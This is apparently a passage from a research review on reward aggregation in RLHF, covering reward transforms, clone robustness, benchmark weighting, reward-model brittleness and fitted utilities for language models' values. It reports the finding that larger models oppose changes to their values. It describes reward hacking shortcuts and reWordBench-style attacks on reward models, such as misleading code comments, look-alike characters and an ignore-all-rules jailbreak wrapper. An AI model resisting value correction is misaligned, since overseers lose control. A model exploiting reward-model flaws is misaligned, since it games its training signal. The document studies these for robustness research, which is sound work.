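The transformation gives diminishing returns. Suppose two answers beat an already good reference answer with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. With β = 1, training on the original rewards multiplies the better answer's relative probability by 10, while training on the transformed rewards multiplies it by 1.01. Training therefore puts less weight on differences that the reward model probably can't detect reliably.

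When an answer is judged on several properties, the target is the probability that it is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer, this is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of the transformed rewards. Adding the transformed rewards therefore acts like requiring every property. The sum is also a form of Nash welfare for objectives, in which zero utility has a clear meaning because the utilities are probabilities.

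| Answer | Chance of being good on A | Chance of being good on B | Sum of original rewards | Chance of both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Uneven | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The balanced and uneven answers tie under the original rewards, measured from the reference answers. The transformed rewards make the balanced answer about 1.8 times as likely relative to the uneven one. Independence between the judgements is a strong assumption, but the balanced answer is better here even without it. However the judgements depend on each other, the chance of being good on both is at least 0.80 for the balanced answer and at most 0.45 for the uneven one. If the probabilities were closer, the dependence could decide which answer is better.

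Choosing the reference answers still amounts to choosing weights. A lower reference for helpfulness makes helpfulness easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on harmlessness sooner. The probabilities also depend on the scale of the Bradley-Terry scores. Doubling one reward model's scores would turn a probability of 0.90 into 0.99.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM-2, with reward models of 220 million parameters. For single objectives, the reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers, and the reference for harmlessness was a polite refusal. The transformed rewards led to higher win rates than the original ones at every level of drift from the starting model, according to two judge models. They also reduced two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the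 reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid with the same reference value for every prompt made results worse.

In the combined test, an answer succeeded if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum, both in RLHF and in best-of-n selection. Transforming a single reward can't change which answer best-of-n selects, but transforming two rewards before adding them can. Best-of-n with few samples also leaves little room for reward hacking, so its improvement supports the claim that the transformed sum acts like a requirement for both properties. These results are from 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gains may not carry over.

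### Other ways to limit trade-offs

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares common transformations and concludes that the reward used in training should be bounded. The log-sigmoid is bounded above but not below, so very bad answers can still receive very large penalties.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed their version from the Inada conditions in economics, under which extra bread is worth a great deal to a starving person and almost nothing to someone with plenty. For their preferred settings, the transformed reward is

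ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above the threshold τ, and 2 × (r − τ) otherwise

The language model Gemma 2B was trained on the sum of a transformed harmlessness reward and an ordinary helpfulness reward, then compared with a model trained on the sum of the two untransformed rewards. A language model judged the comparisons, and the win rates exclude ties.

| Slope below threshold | Diminishing returns above | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
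|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| 1 | Yes | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| 2 | No | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The preferred settings made the model less harmful with no loss of helpfulness. The reward in the middle row differs from the plain sum only in giving less credit for harmlessness above the threshold, which should make the model less evasive. Instead, the model dodged so many questions that it almost never won on helpfulness, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the results.

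The formula also departs from the Inada conditions at the low end, where its slope stays at 2 however bad the answer is. Using a threshold of zero for every prompt was another problem, because each prompt's zero is arbitrary in a Bradley-Terry reward model. The same threshold could therefore be strict on one prompt and lenient on another.

Another option is to apply variance normalization to each prompt separately, by subtracting the mean score of the sampled answers on each objective and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. The table compares the methods for an objective on which three answers score −3, 0 and 3, with the reference or threshold at 0.

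| Method | Gain from −3 to 0 | Gain from 0 to 3 | Effect of adding a constant to one objective on one prompt | Effect of doubling one objective's scores everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.00 | 3.00 | None | That objective counts twice as much |
| Log-sigmoid | 2.36 | 0.64 | None, if the reference answer's score moves too | Changes the trade-offs |
| Inada, fixed threshold | 6.00 | 1.39 | Changes the trade-offs | Changes the trade-offs |
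| Per-prompt standardization | 1.22 | 1.22 | None | None |

Standardization is the only method here that is invariant under both changes, but it discards how much is at stake on each prompt. Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 3 and 1 for helpfulness, and 2.00 and 2.01 for harmlessness. After standardization, they score 1 and −1 for helpfulness, and −1 and 1 for harmlessness. The totals are equal, so a negligible difference in harmlessness cancels a large difference in helpfulness. The difference in harmlessness between a safe and a lethal answer to a question about medicine doses would count no more than the difference between these two cooking answers. Standardizing the total after adding the objectives avoids this, but the original units still determine how much each objective counts.

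## Do verdicts change when outcomes are duplicated, split, reworded or given new features?

Listing the same option twice can change the result of variance normalization, one way of putting people's scores on a common scale. It can also change the result of ordinary reward training. Better units can't fix this, because the problem comes from how often an outcome appears in the data, or in what form.

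### Why a second copy can change the winner

Adding a near-duplicate candidate can change which side wins an election. Suppose 60% of voters want a tax cut and 40% oppose it. With one candidate on each side, the tax cutter wins. If two nearly identical tax cutters run and get 30% each, their opponent wins with 40%. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a requirement, independence of clones, that rules this out. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. If a voting rule meets the requirement, removing one clone never changes whether a given candidate outside the clone group wins, or whether some member of the group wins.

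Reward training fails this requirement because it ranks answers as Borda count does, by their average win rate against the other answers in the data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why. A Bradley-Terry fit adjusts each answer's score until its average predicted win rate equals its average observed one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a higher observed average means a higher score. (This assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.)

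*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three answers. Forty percent of annotators rank them a, b, c; 30% rank them c, a, b; and 30% rank them b, c, a. All annotators choose with Bradley-Terry noise. In the averages below, an answer wins half its comparisons with itself or its copy.

| Answer | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Average, one copy of c | Average, two copies of c |
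|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 64% | 45% | **53.0%** | 51.0% |
| b | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50.0% | **53.5%** |
| c | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47.0% | 47.8% |

Adding a second copy of answer c moves b ahead of a, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Answer b usually beats c and a usually loses to it, so with two copies of c, both results count twice.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that standard RLHF also fails a stronger requirement, that no third answer may change the order of two others. This requirement is too strict, as it was for methods of normalizing people's scores. Independence of clones is easier to achieve, and some voting rules satisfy it.

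Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to handle. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a language model tends to phrase a few substantive answers in many ways, and the number of variants partly reflects how the developer sampled and filtered them.

Procaccia and colleagues therefore define robustness to approximate clones. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that, when an answer within ε of an existing one is added, the two answers' scores differ by at most δ and no existing answer's score changes by more than δ. The definition covers every score, not just the winner's, because training uses all of them. It applies only when observed win rates match the true ones, because with little data, comparisons involving a near-copy give the developer new information about the original.

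### Giving crowded answers less weight

Their remedy uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Each answer becomes a point in a space S of possible answers. Its weight w(y) is the share of S that lies closer to y than to any other answer in the data. Training then minimizes

−Σ w(y) w(z) P(y preferred to z) × ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))) + (λ/2) × Σ w(y) r(y)²

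The first sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with a weight on each comparison, and the second keeps the scores from growing without limit. The scores now follow the weighted average win rate. If the two copies of c share c's original weight, a and b return to their old averages and a stays ahead.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's utilities for any two answers differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the answers' embeddings. When the answers are evenly spread over S, the method gives the same scores as ordinary training.

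They illustrate the weights with a square that has answers at three corners. The answers at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding an answer at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The new answer and its neighbour at (1, 1) together get 0.42, but 0.395 of that goes to the new answer and 0.025 to the old one.

This lopsided split hardly matters for reward training, where the two neighbours get nearly equal scores anyway, but it is more of a concern where the individual weights matter. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticize the method for giving close neighbours very different weights. They warn that this could let an attacker divert weight from an original by adding a carefully placed near-copy.

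Procaccia and colleagues also tested their method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions that focused on romance, art or food. It also simulated the annotators, who had the same three rankings as in the table, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons used these three topics, and another added "restaurants", a near-copy of food. Adding restaurants moved the highest average score from romance to art under ordinary training, but the averages stayed about the same when training used the weights.

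The case study confirms the mechanism, but the researchers designed the population to produce it. They acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris might mix the topics, and that they don't know how often clones cause problems in practice.

The guarantee also depends on the embedding, the distance measure and S. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developer has to specify which responses count as close instead of detecting duplicates. A bad specification could be dangerous. For example, an embedding might place "take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" close together, since they differ by one character, although one dose may be safe and the other lethal. The proof's assumption would then hold only with a very large multiple, and the guarantee would be weak at realistic distances.

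Another option is to drop scores and use NLHF, which trains a model to win at least half its comparisons against any rival. Without a limit on drift, the target mix of answers is called a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues note that exact clones don't affect it but approximate ones can, however close they are. For example, if a prompt has only one possible answer, that answer gets all the probability, but adding a near-copy that 50.1% of people prefer moves all the probability to the copy. Users would barely notice the change, so failing the formal definition isn't always harmful. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) suggests a stricter goal for RLHF, composition consistency, which also constrains which member of a clone group wins.

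### Splitting a benchmark in two

Tests can have clones as well, and these can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 80 for honesty and 50 for harmlessness, while model B scores 60 and 75. B has the higher average. If someone splits the honesty test into two similar halves and counts each as a separate test, A has the higher average.

| Tests and weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
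| Two tests, equal weights | 65.0 | **67.5** |
| Honesty split in two, equal weights | **70.0** | 65.0 |
| Honesty split in two, weights that account for overlap | 65.4 | **67.3** |

More sophisticated averages can have the same problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Their formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α:

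score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Dividing C and D by a constant and multiplying α by it leaves every prediction unchanged, as does adding a constant to both C and D. The paper removes this freedom by setting the slope (α) of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty (D) to 0. This does not address splitting, and the paper acknowledges that dividing a benchmark into two similar ones essentially doubles its weight, although the questions and answers stay the same.

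They suggest fitting the formula to individual questions instead. Each question would then count once, however the questions were grouped into benchmarks. But benchmarks with more questions would have more influence. MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, could outweigh a carefully made test with 50. Near-duplicate questions would also still count several times.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose weights for this situation. The evaluator supplies a distance between tasks and draws a ball of radius r around each task. Each point inside at least one ball contributes one unit of weight, divided equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. A task's final weight is its share of the total.

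The last row of the table uses these weights. The two halves of the honesty test are at 0 and 0.1 on a line, and the harmlessness test is at 10. With r = 1, each ball is an interval of length 2. The first two overlap almost completely and together cover 2.1 units, while the third covers 2. Each half of the honesty test therefore gets 25.6% of the weight, and harmlessness gets 48.8%. B stays ahead, as before the split.

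The winner depends on the radius r. If r is below 0.05, no balls overlap, each of the three tasks gets a third of the weight, and A wins again. The evaluator still has to decide how similar two tasks must be to share weight.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that no weighting rule can meet three reasonable demands at once: a group of near-duplicates keeps a fixed total weight, tasks in symmetric positions get equal weights, and close neighbours get nearly equal weights. Suppose three similar tasks share a weight of one half. If two of them are far closer to each other than to the third, those two count as one task, so the third gets a quarter and the others get an eighth each. But as the whole group shrinks to a point, all three become close neighbours, and their weights should approach a sixth each. The researchers keep nearly equal weights for neighbours and let the group's total vary a little.

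### How much wording moves reward models

Merging and weighting help when two versions of an answer appear in the data. A reward model also has to score new wordings, and it may have learned to respond to features of the text that don't affect quality.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested this by altering items from RewardBench. They used 28 transformations of three types:

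- **Controlled changes** follow a template, such as adding quotation marks or a meaningless web address.
- **Naturalistic changes** imitate real noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors and speech recognition mistakes.
- **Targeted changes** apply to code, mathematics or safety prompts.

They tested ten reward models from near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven score each answer separately, and three are language models that read both answers and pick one. The table gives the accuracy of three of the ten before and after selected changes, where guessing would give 50%.

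| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading comments in code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
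| One of the jailbreak prompts | 91% → 90% | 87% → 32% | 92% → 89% |

The misleading comments were "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the faulty one. These comments don't affect how either program runs, but the accuracy of eight of the ten reward models fell below 50%. When both programs had "# bad" after every line, most models' accuracy changed little, so the misleading labels caused most of the drop.

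In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct answer always puts its result in a box, and the wrong answer always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced most models' accuracy, which suggests that they had partly learned to prefer the box. A jailbreak test wraps a harmful request in instructions to ignore all rules. The reward model should still prefer the refusal, but one 70-billion-parameter model did so 8% of the time, down from 91% without those instructions.

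These changes also affect how reward models rank against each other. Of the seven models that score each answer separately, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations. A developer who chose it from the leaderboard might have chosen a different model if the wording had been different.

Some transformations barely affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically. Wu and colleagues warn that this may make reinforcement learning unstable. The language model can produce any wording during training, so it will learn to favour whichever phrasing of an answer scores higher, even if readers see no difference.

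### Training reward models to ignore wording

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer y with a human rating s and a paraphrase y', the loss is

(r(y) − s)² + α × (r(y) − r(y'))²

with α = 10 in the main experiments. The first term fits the rating, and the second penalizes any difference between the two wordings. The table compares the result with ordinary training. "Altered" covers all the applicable transformations, not only paraphrases.

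| Type of item | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, altered | Consistent, original | Consistent, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Consistency training reduced the drop in accuracy in every category, but part of the reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original items. For safety, the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points even though accuracy fell on both versions of the items. Reporting only the drop would make this look like progress, and a reward model that gave every answer the same score would have no drop.

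Adding the paraphrases to the training data with the original ratings helped less than the consistency penalty. For chat, it reduced the drop from 15.3 points to 12.2, while the penalty reduced it to 7.9. The penalty also helped with transformations other than paraphrasing. For reasoning, it reduced the average drop under those transformations from 21.9 to 16.6 points, although the drop under paraphrasing rose from 4.9 to 5.5.

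The more consistent reward model also picked better answers. A language model judge preferred its results in up to 59% of comparisons when each reward model chose the best of 64 answers or supplied such answers for further training. A preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result, because the consistent model still won 52–58% of comparisons between answers whose lengths differed by at most three tokens.

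Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, question using paraphrases for this purpose, because rewriting an answer may unintentionally change its content. Their method, Crome, first asks a language model which attributes determine quality, such as accuracy or relevance. It then creates pairs of answers that differ in one of those attributes and trains the reward model to prefer the better one. To teach the reward model what to ignore, it pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither addresses the question.

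Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct reWordBench because its creators hadn't released it. On this reconstruction, Crome improved accuracy by up to 9.1% and beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 transformations. When a weaker language model created the training pairs, Crome's average accuracy on altered items was 67.9%, compared with 64.7% for an earlier robust method and 60.0% for ordinary training. In the main version, Crome's accuracy still fell by about a fifth between RewardBench and reWordBench, so at best Crome greatly reduced the problem without eliminating it.

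The tie labels are debatable too. Instructions for making a bomb and a polite refusal are both irrelevant to a request for a pasta recipe, but they aren't equally good. Crome still scored higher than ordinary training on safety items, with 87.1% accuracy compared with 77.5% for one base model.

The best way to create ties also depended on the test. Using unrelated questions gave the highest average on RewardBench, while on reWordBench it was rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one.

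### When a rewording changes the outcome

A drop in accuracy after a change to the text counts against a reward model only if the change would have left people's preferences the same. Wu and colleagues accept that exact equivalence is hard to guarantee. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer keeps its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, which could justify a lower score. They therefore mostly test whether the model still ranks two answers in the same order after both undergo the same kind of change, since a loss of style that affects both equally shouldn't reverse the order.

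This weaker test can still go wrong. If people preferred one answer because it was better written, having the same language model paraphrase both may remove the advantage. A paraphrased haiku may no longer be a haiku. In an example from the benchmark, converting an answer to speech and back to text turned "sharks" into "sharps". Another transformation deletes a random word, which could be "not". For several automatic changes, the researchers required only a similarity score above 0.7 between the original and altered text, and they checked a small sample by hand.

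How serious a drop in accuracy is depends on the change that caused it. Human readers can't see when characters have been swapped for look-alikes, so the resulting drop of more than 30 points in the table is clearly a fault. A preference for faulty code marked "# good" is also clearly a fault. Part of the 8 to 16 points lost to paraphrasing may be justified, because rewording can change which option people prefer. Wu and colleagues call their accuracy results a lower bound on the effect of brittleness, because scores can move without reversing the order. The bound holds only for changes that don't affect people's preferences. Evaluators can check whether a change affects preferences by asking people to compare a sample of the altered pairs. Similarly, when researchers ask language models about the models' own preferences, inconsistent answers may reflect differences in the substance of the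 questions.

### The same feature in different units

Reparameterization can affect a reward even when the text stays exactly the same. Suppose a reward model scores an answer as

w₁ × length + w₂ × number of sources

with length in thousands of words. The only training example is an answer with 1,000 words and one source, which a person rated 1. The weights must satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1, so 0.9 and 0.1 fit as well as 0.2 and 0.8. A common way to choose is to take the smallest weights, meaning those with the lowest w₁² + w₂². This gives 0.5 each.

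If we instead measure length in hundreds of words, the same answer has a length of 10. The condition becomes 10w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are 10/101 and 1/101. Length then contributes 10 × 10/101 of the rating, or 99%.

| Unit of length | Share of the rating due to length | Score of 1,500 words, no sources | Score of 200 words, two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of words | 50% | 0.75 | **1.10** |
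| Hundreds of words | 99% | **1.49** | 0.22 |

The short answer with sources is better under the first unit, but the long answer without sources is better under the second. The training data don't favour either version, because both fit the data perfectly.

The choice came from the regularizer, a rule or penalty that favours some solutions over others, usually to stop a model from fitting noise. This one penalizes large weights, and a feature with large numbers needs only a small weight to have a large effect. Multiplying the length values by k gives length a share of k²/(k² + 1). Removing the explicit penalty doesn't necessarily help, because a linear model like this one ends at the same smallest weights if it is trained by gradient descent on squared error with all weights starting at zero.

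The capability scale of Ho and colleagues may have a mild form of this problem, since their fit also penalizes large parameters. The size of those parameters depends on the scale's unit, which is fixed by setting WinoGrande's slope to 1. A different anchor could therefore change the fitted capabilities by more than a conversion of units.

### Penalizing predictions instead of weights

The usual remedy is to standardize each feature by dividing it by its standard deviation in the data. Measuring length in hundreds of words instead of thousands multiplies both the lengths and their standard deviation by 10, so the standardized lengths stay the same. But the standard deviation depends on which answers are in the data, so adding near-copies can change it.

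Standardizing also doesn't help with duplicate features. Suppose the data list length twice, once in words and once in characters, and the rated answer has a standardized value of 1 on all three features. The smallest weights are then a third each, so length gets two thirds of the credit instead of half.

A regularizer can instead penalize differences in predicted reward between reference pairs of answers, such as one pair that differs only by 1,000 words and another that differs only by one source. The chosen reward is then the one that fits the data with the smallest sum of squared differences across these pairs. The penalty is w₁² + w₂² if length is measured in thousands of words, and (10w₁)² + w₂² if it is measured in hundreds. In both cases, length and sources each contribute half of the rating. Listing length twice also makes no difference, because the penalty depends only on the combined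 effect of the two length features.

The evaluator still has to choose the reference pairs, and using a pair that differs by 10,000 words would penalize credit for length much more heavily. But other people can read the answers in a pair and dispute the choice, while a choice of units may go unnoticed in a data file. The weighted method of Procaccia and colleagues and the consistency penalty of Wu and colleagues both act on predicted scores in this way.

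Changing a reward model's features, unlike changing their units, changes which rewards the model can express. Suppose every annotator prefers a 300-word answer to a 400-word one, and both to a 100-word one. A reward model that multiplies length by a single weight can't rank the middle length first. The longer answer wins two of the three comparisons, and those two have the largest differences in length, so training produces a positive weight. The model then gives the 400-word answer the highest score, although every annotator prefers the 300-word one.

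Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a broad family of training losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can contradict a unanimous preference in this way when the reward is linear in fixed features. This can happen without a regularizer, and changing the units of length wouldn't prevent it. Adding the square of length as a second feature would help, because the score could then peak at a middle length. But each added feature gives the model more ways to fit the same data, and unless people compare answers that differ in that feature, the regularizer determines its weight.

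## Which claims about a language model's values survive a change of utility scale?

Researchers have also fitted utility scales to the choices of language models. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also reported that language models' values become more alike as the models become more capable, and that most models cluster together politically. These claims all rely on fitted utilities, but not all of them depend on the gaps between those utilities.

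### From forced choices to utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes, because a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Averaging the answers from both orders then gives a 50–50 split, which the researchers treat as indifference.

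They then fitted a random-utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next. It follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every μ and σ by the same positive number changes no probability, and neither does adding a constant to every μ. The means therefore form an interval scale at best, and the gaps between them depend on the assumption of normal noise, as they do for any link function. A separate fit for each language model also leaves each one with its own zero and unit.

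| Claim | What the researchers calculated | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences are transitive | Share of triples of outcomes that form a cycle | Order |
| A utility function fits the choices | Share of held-out choices whose winner it predicts | Order |
| Models act on their utilities | Share of open questions answered with the highest-utility option | Order |
| Models discount the future | Later payment that a model picks half the time over $1,000 now | Order, if the tested payments are close together |
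| Some lives count for more than others | Quantities at which two fitted curves are equally high | Gaps, unless the model directly compared those quantities |
| Models value gambles by expected utility | Difference between a gamble's utility and the average utility of its prizes | Gaps |
| Models' values converge | Cosine similarity and standard deviation between lists of utilities | Gaps, a zero and, for the standard deviation, a shared unit |
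| Models resemble certain politicians | Correlations and a map of the main differences | Gaps |
| Larger models oppose changes to their values | Correlation between the size of a change and its utility | Gaps |

The last row would still depend on utility gaps even with a rank correlation, because the researchers measure the size of a change by the utility gap between two outcomes whose order it would reverse. A monotone transformation can change which gaps are largest.

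### Claims that need only order

For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples. This calculation uses only the choices, so rescaling utilities can't change the result.

Like a reward model's accuracy, the accuracy of the fitted utilities depends only on their order. The researchers reduced each prediction and each held-out choice to a winner before comparing them, and the predicted winner is always the outcome with the higher mean utility. High accuracy therefore shows only that a ranking describes the choices well.

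A claim that depends only on the order of a model's preferences can still be wrong. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, tested whether the coherence found in the original study extends beyond a fixed list of outcomes. They took 100 outcomes, mostly from that study's list, and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They then compared all seven versions with the same 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B, so the share of comparisons that A wins should never fall as A improves.

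| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since losing one extra trial out of 20 at any of the six steps makes a curve fail. Still, the mid-sized model did best, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with model size. The kind of improvement also seems to matter. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for saving different numbers of people or animals from the same group, and the rank correlation between the number saved and its utility averaged 0.9998. Models may respond reliably to a visible number and still be inconsistent about improvements described in words.

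The ranking can also depend on what the model is doing when it chooses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) placed the choices inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Across five models and 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but the order within categories varied substantially. Mazeika and colleagues had found stable utilities across translations, typing errors and unrelated software logs, but none of these changes the task the model is choosing for.

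### How an exchange rate depends on a curve

Suppose a model is indifferent between saving one person from country X and ten from country Y. The two outcomes rank equally, and they still do after any monotone transformation of the utility scale. An evaluator could find this indifference point directly by varying the number of people from Y until the model chose each option half the time.

Mazeika and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities N of each good:

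U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They then calculated the quantities of two goods at which the fitted curves give equal utility. To see how much these quantities depend on the scale, suppose saving 1, 10 and 100 people from Y has utilities 0, 1 and 2. The table shows how many people from Y must be saved to match the utility of saving one person from X, according to the fitted curve, for two possible values of that utility. For each row, we apply one increasing function to all the utilities and then fit the curve again.

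| Numbers used | One person from X has utility 1 | One person from X has utility 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 10 | 1,000 |
| Square roots | 19 | 205 |
| Squares | 5 | 46,000 |

With a utility of 1, a direct comparison would still give 10 in every row. With a utility of 3, saving one person from X ranks above saving any tested number of people from Y, so the ranking shows only that the exchange rate is above 100, and any more precise estimate has to come from the curve.

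The researchers left out goods for which the curve's mean squared error exceeded 0.05. This guards against poor fits, but both sets of utilities in this example would pass, since the original utilities have no error and their square roots have an error of only 0.02. Which goods are left out also depends on the unit, because doubling all utilities quadruples the squared error.

Even if the utility curves fit perfectly, there may be no single exchange rate between lives in two groups. Suppose saving N people has utility ln(N) + 1 for group X and 2 × ln(N) for group Y. Then one person from X is worth 1.6 from Y, but 100 people from X are worth only 16 from Y. The rate is the same at every quantity only if both curves have the same slope in ln(N), so a headline such as "ten for one" should specify the quantities.

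Small changes in utility can also produce large changes in exchange rates. In Zhou and Ackerman's fit for DeepSeek V3.2, saving one Christian has a utility of −2.57 and saving 1,000 has a utility of 2.49. On a logarithmic curve through these points, a utility increase of 0.66 corresponds to saving about two and a half times as many people. This helps explain why Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates changed between contexts by a median factor of 2.47, although the broad ranking hardly moved.

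A claim about a model's values can also depend on whether the model was forced to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave GPT-4o a rating scale with a neutral midpoint, and the model consistently valued lives from different countries equally. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covered 24 models, the share of neutral answers to direct questions about preferences ranged from 48.2% to 100%. These neutral answers don't show that the forced choices were random, because training could well have taught a model to deny valuing lives unequally when asked outright, a possibility Mazeika and colleagues anticipated. But they do limit the claim "GPT-4o values these lives unequally" to the forced-choice format, and fitting a better curve to the choices wouldn't remove that limit.

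### Which politician does a model resemble?

For the political comparison, the researchers fitted utilities for 150 policy proposals. They also had Llama 3.3 70B play more than 30 politicians and other political entities, and fitted utilities to its choices in each role. The correlation between two politicians' utilities ranged from 0.98, for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to 0.13, for Sanders and Donald Trump. The researchers mapped the politicians and language models together using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which lists of numbers differ most.

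Changing the zero or unit of either list doesn't change the correlation between them, but changing the relative sizes of the gaps between a list's numbers can. Suppose a model ranks four policies, and two politicians rank them the same way except that P swaps the model's top two and Q swaps its bottom two. The table assigns the same four numbers, from worst to best, to all three rankings.

| Utilities, worst to best | Model's correlation with P | Model's correlation with Q |
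|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0, 1, 2, 6 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 0, 4, 5, 6 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

All three rows represent the same opinions, yet the model resembles Q in the second row and P in the third. An ordinal measure, such as the number of pairs of policies ranked in the same order, would avoid this. The model agrees with P on five of the six pairs, and with Q on five of the six, whichever scale is used. A difference as large as the one between 0.98 and 0.13 probably reflects real disagreement about order, but smaller differences in position on the map are less reliable.

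The claim that models' values converge depends on the zero point and unit of their utility scales. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of utilities, changes when a constant is added to one list. It equals the correlation only when both lists average zero. Multiplying all the utilities by ten also increases the standard deviation between models, so a decline in that deviation as models become more capable is meaningful only if the models' utilities share a unit.

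In one of the study's interventions, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. The trained model matched the assembly's majority on 90.6% of held-out questions, up from 73.2%. This result is ordinal, so no change of utility scale affects it.

### Do the gaps agree with other evidence?

Choices among gambles also provide information about the gaps between utilities. If a model's utility for a 50% chance of $100 lies halfway between its utilities for $100 and for nothing, the gaps inferred from its noisy choices match those implied by its choices among gambles. Mazeika and colleagues found that the average mismatch shrank as models became more capable, even when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, as with an election. This is their best evidence that the gaps are more than a product of the normal curve, because squaring the utilities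 would generally destroy such a match. But they measured the mismatch in units of utility, so comparing it between models again requires a shared unit.

A study of language models as stand-ins for people found much less agreement. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models short descriptions of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and separately how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. If v is the stated value of an item, the answer for offer y at price q compared with offer x at price p should be

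[v(y) − q] − [v(x) − p]

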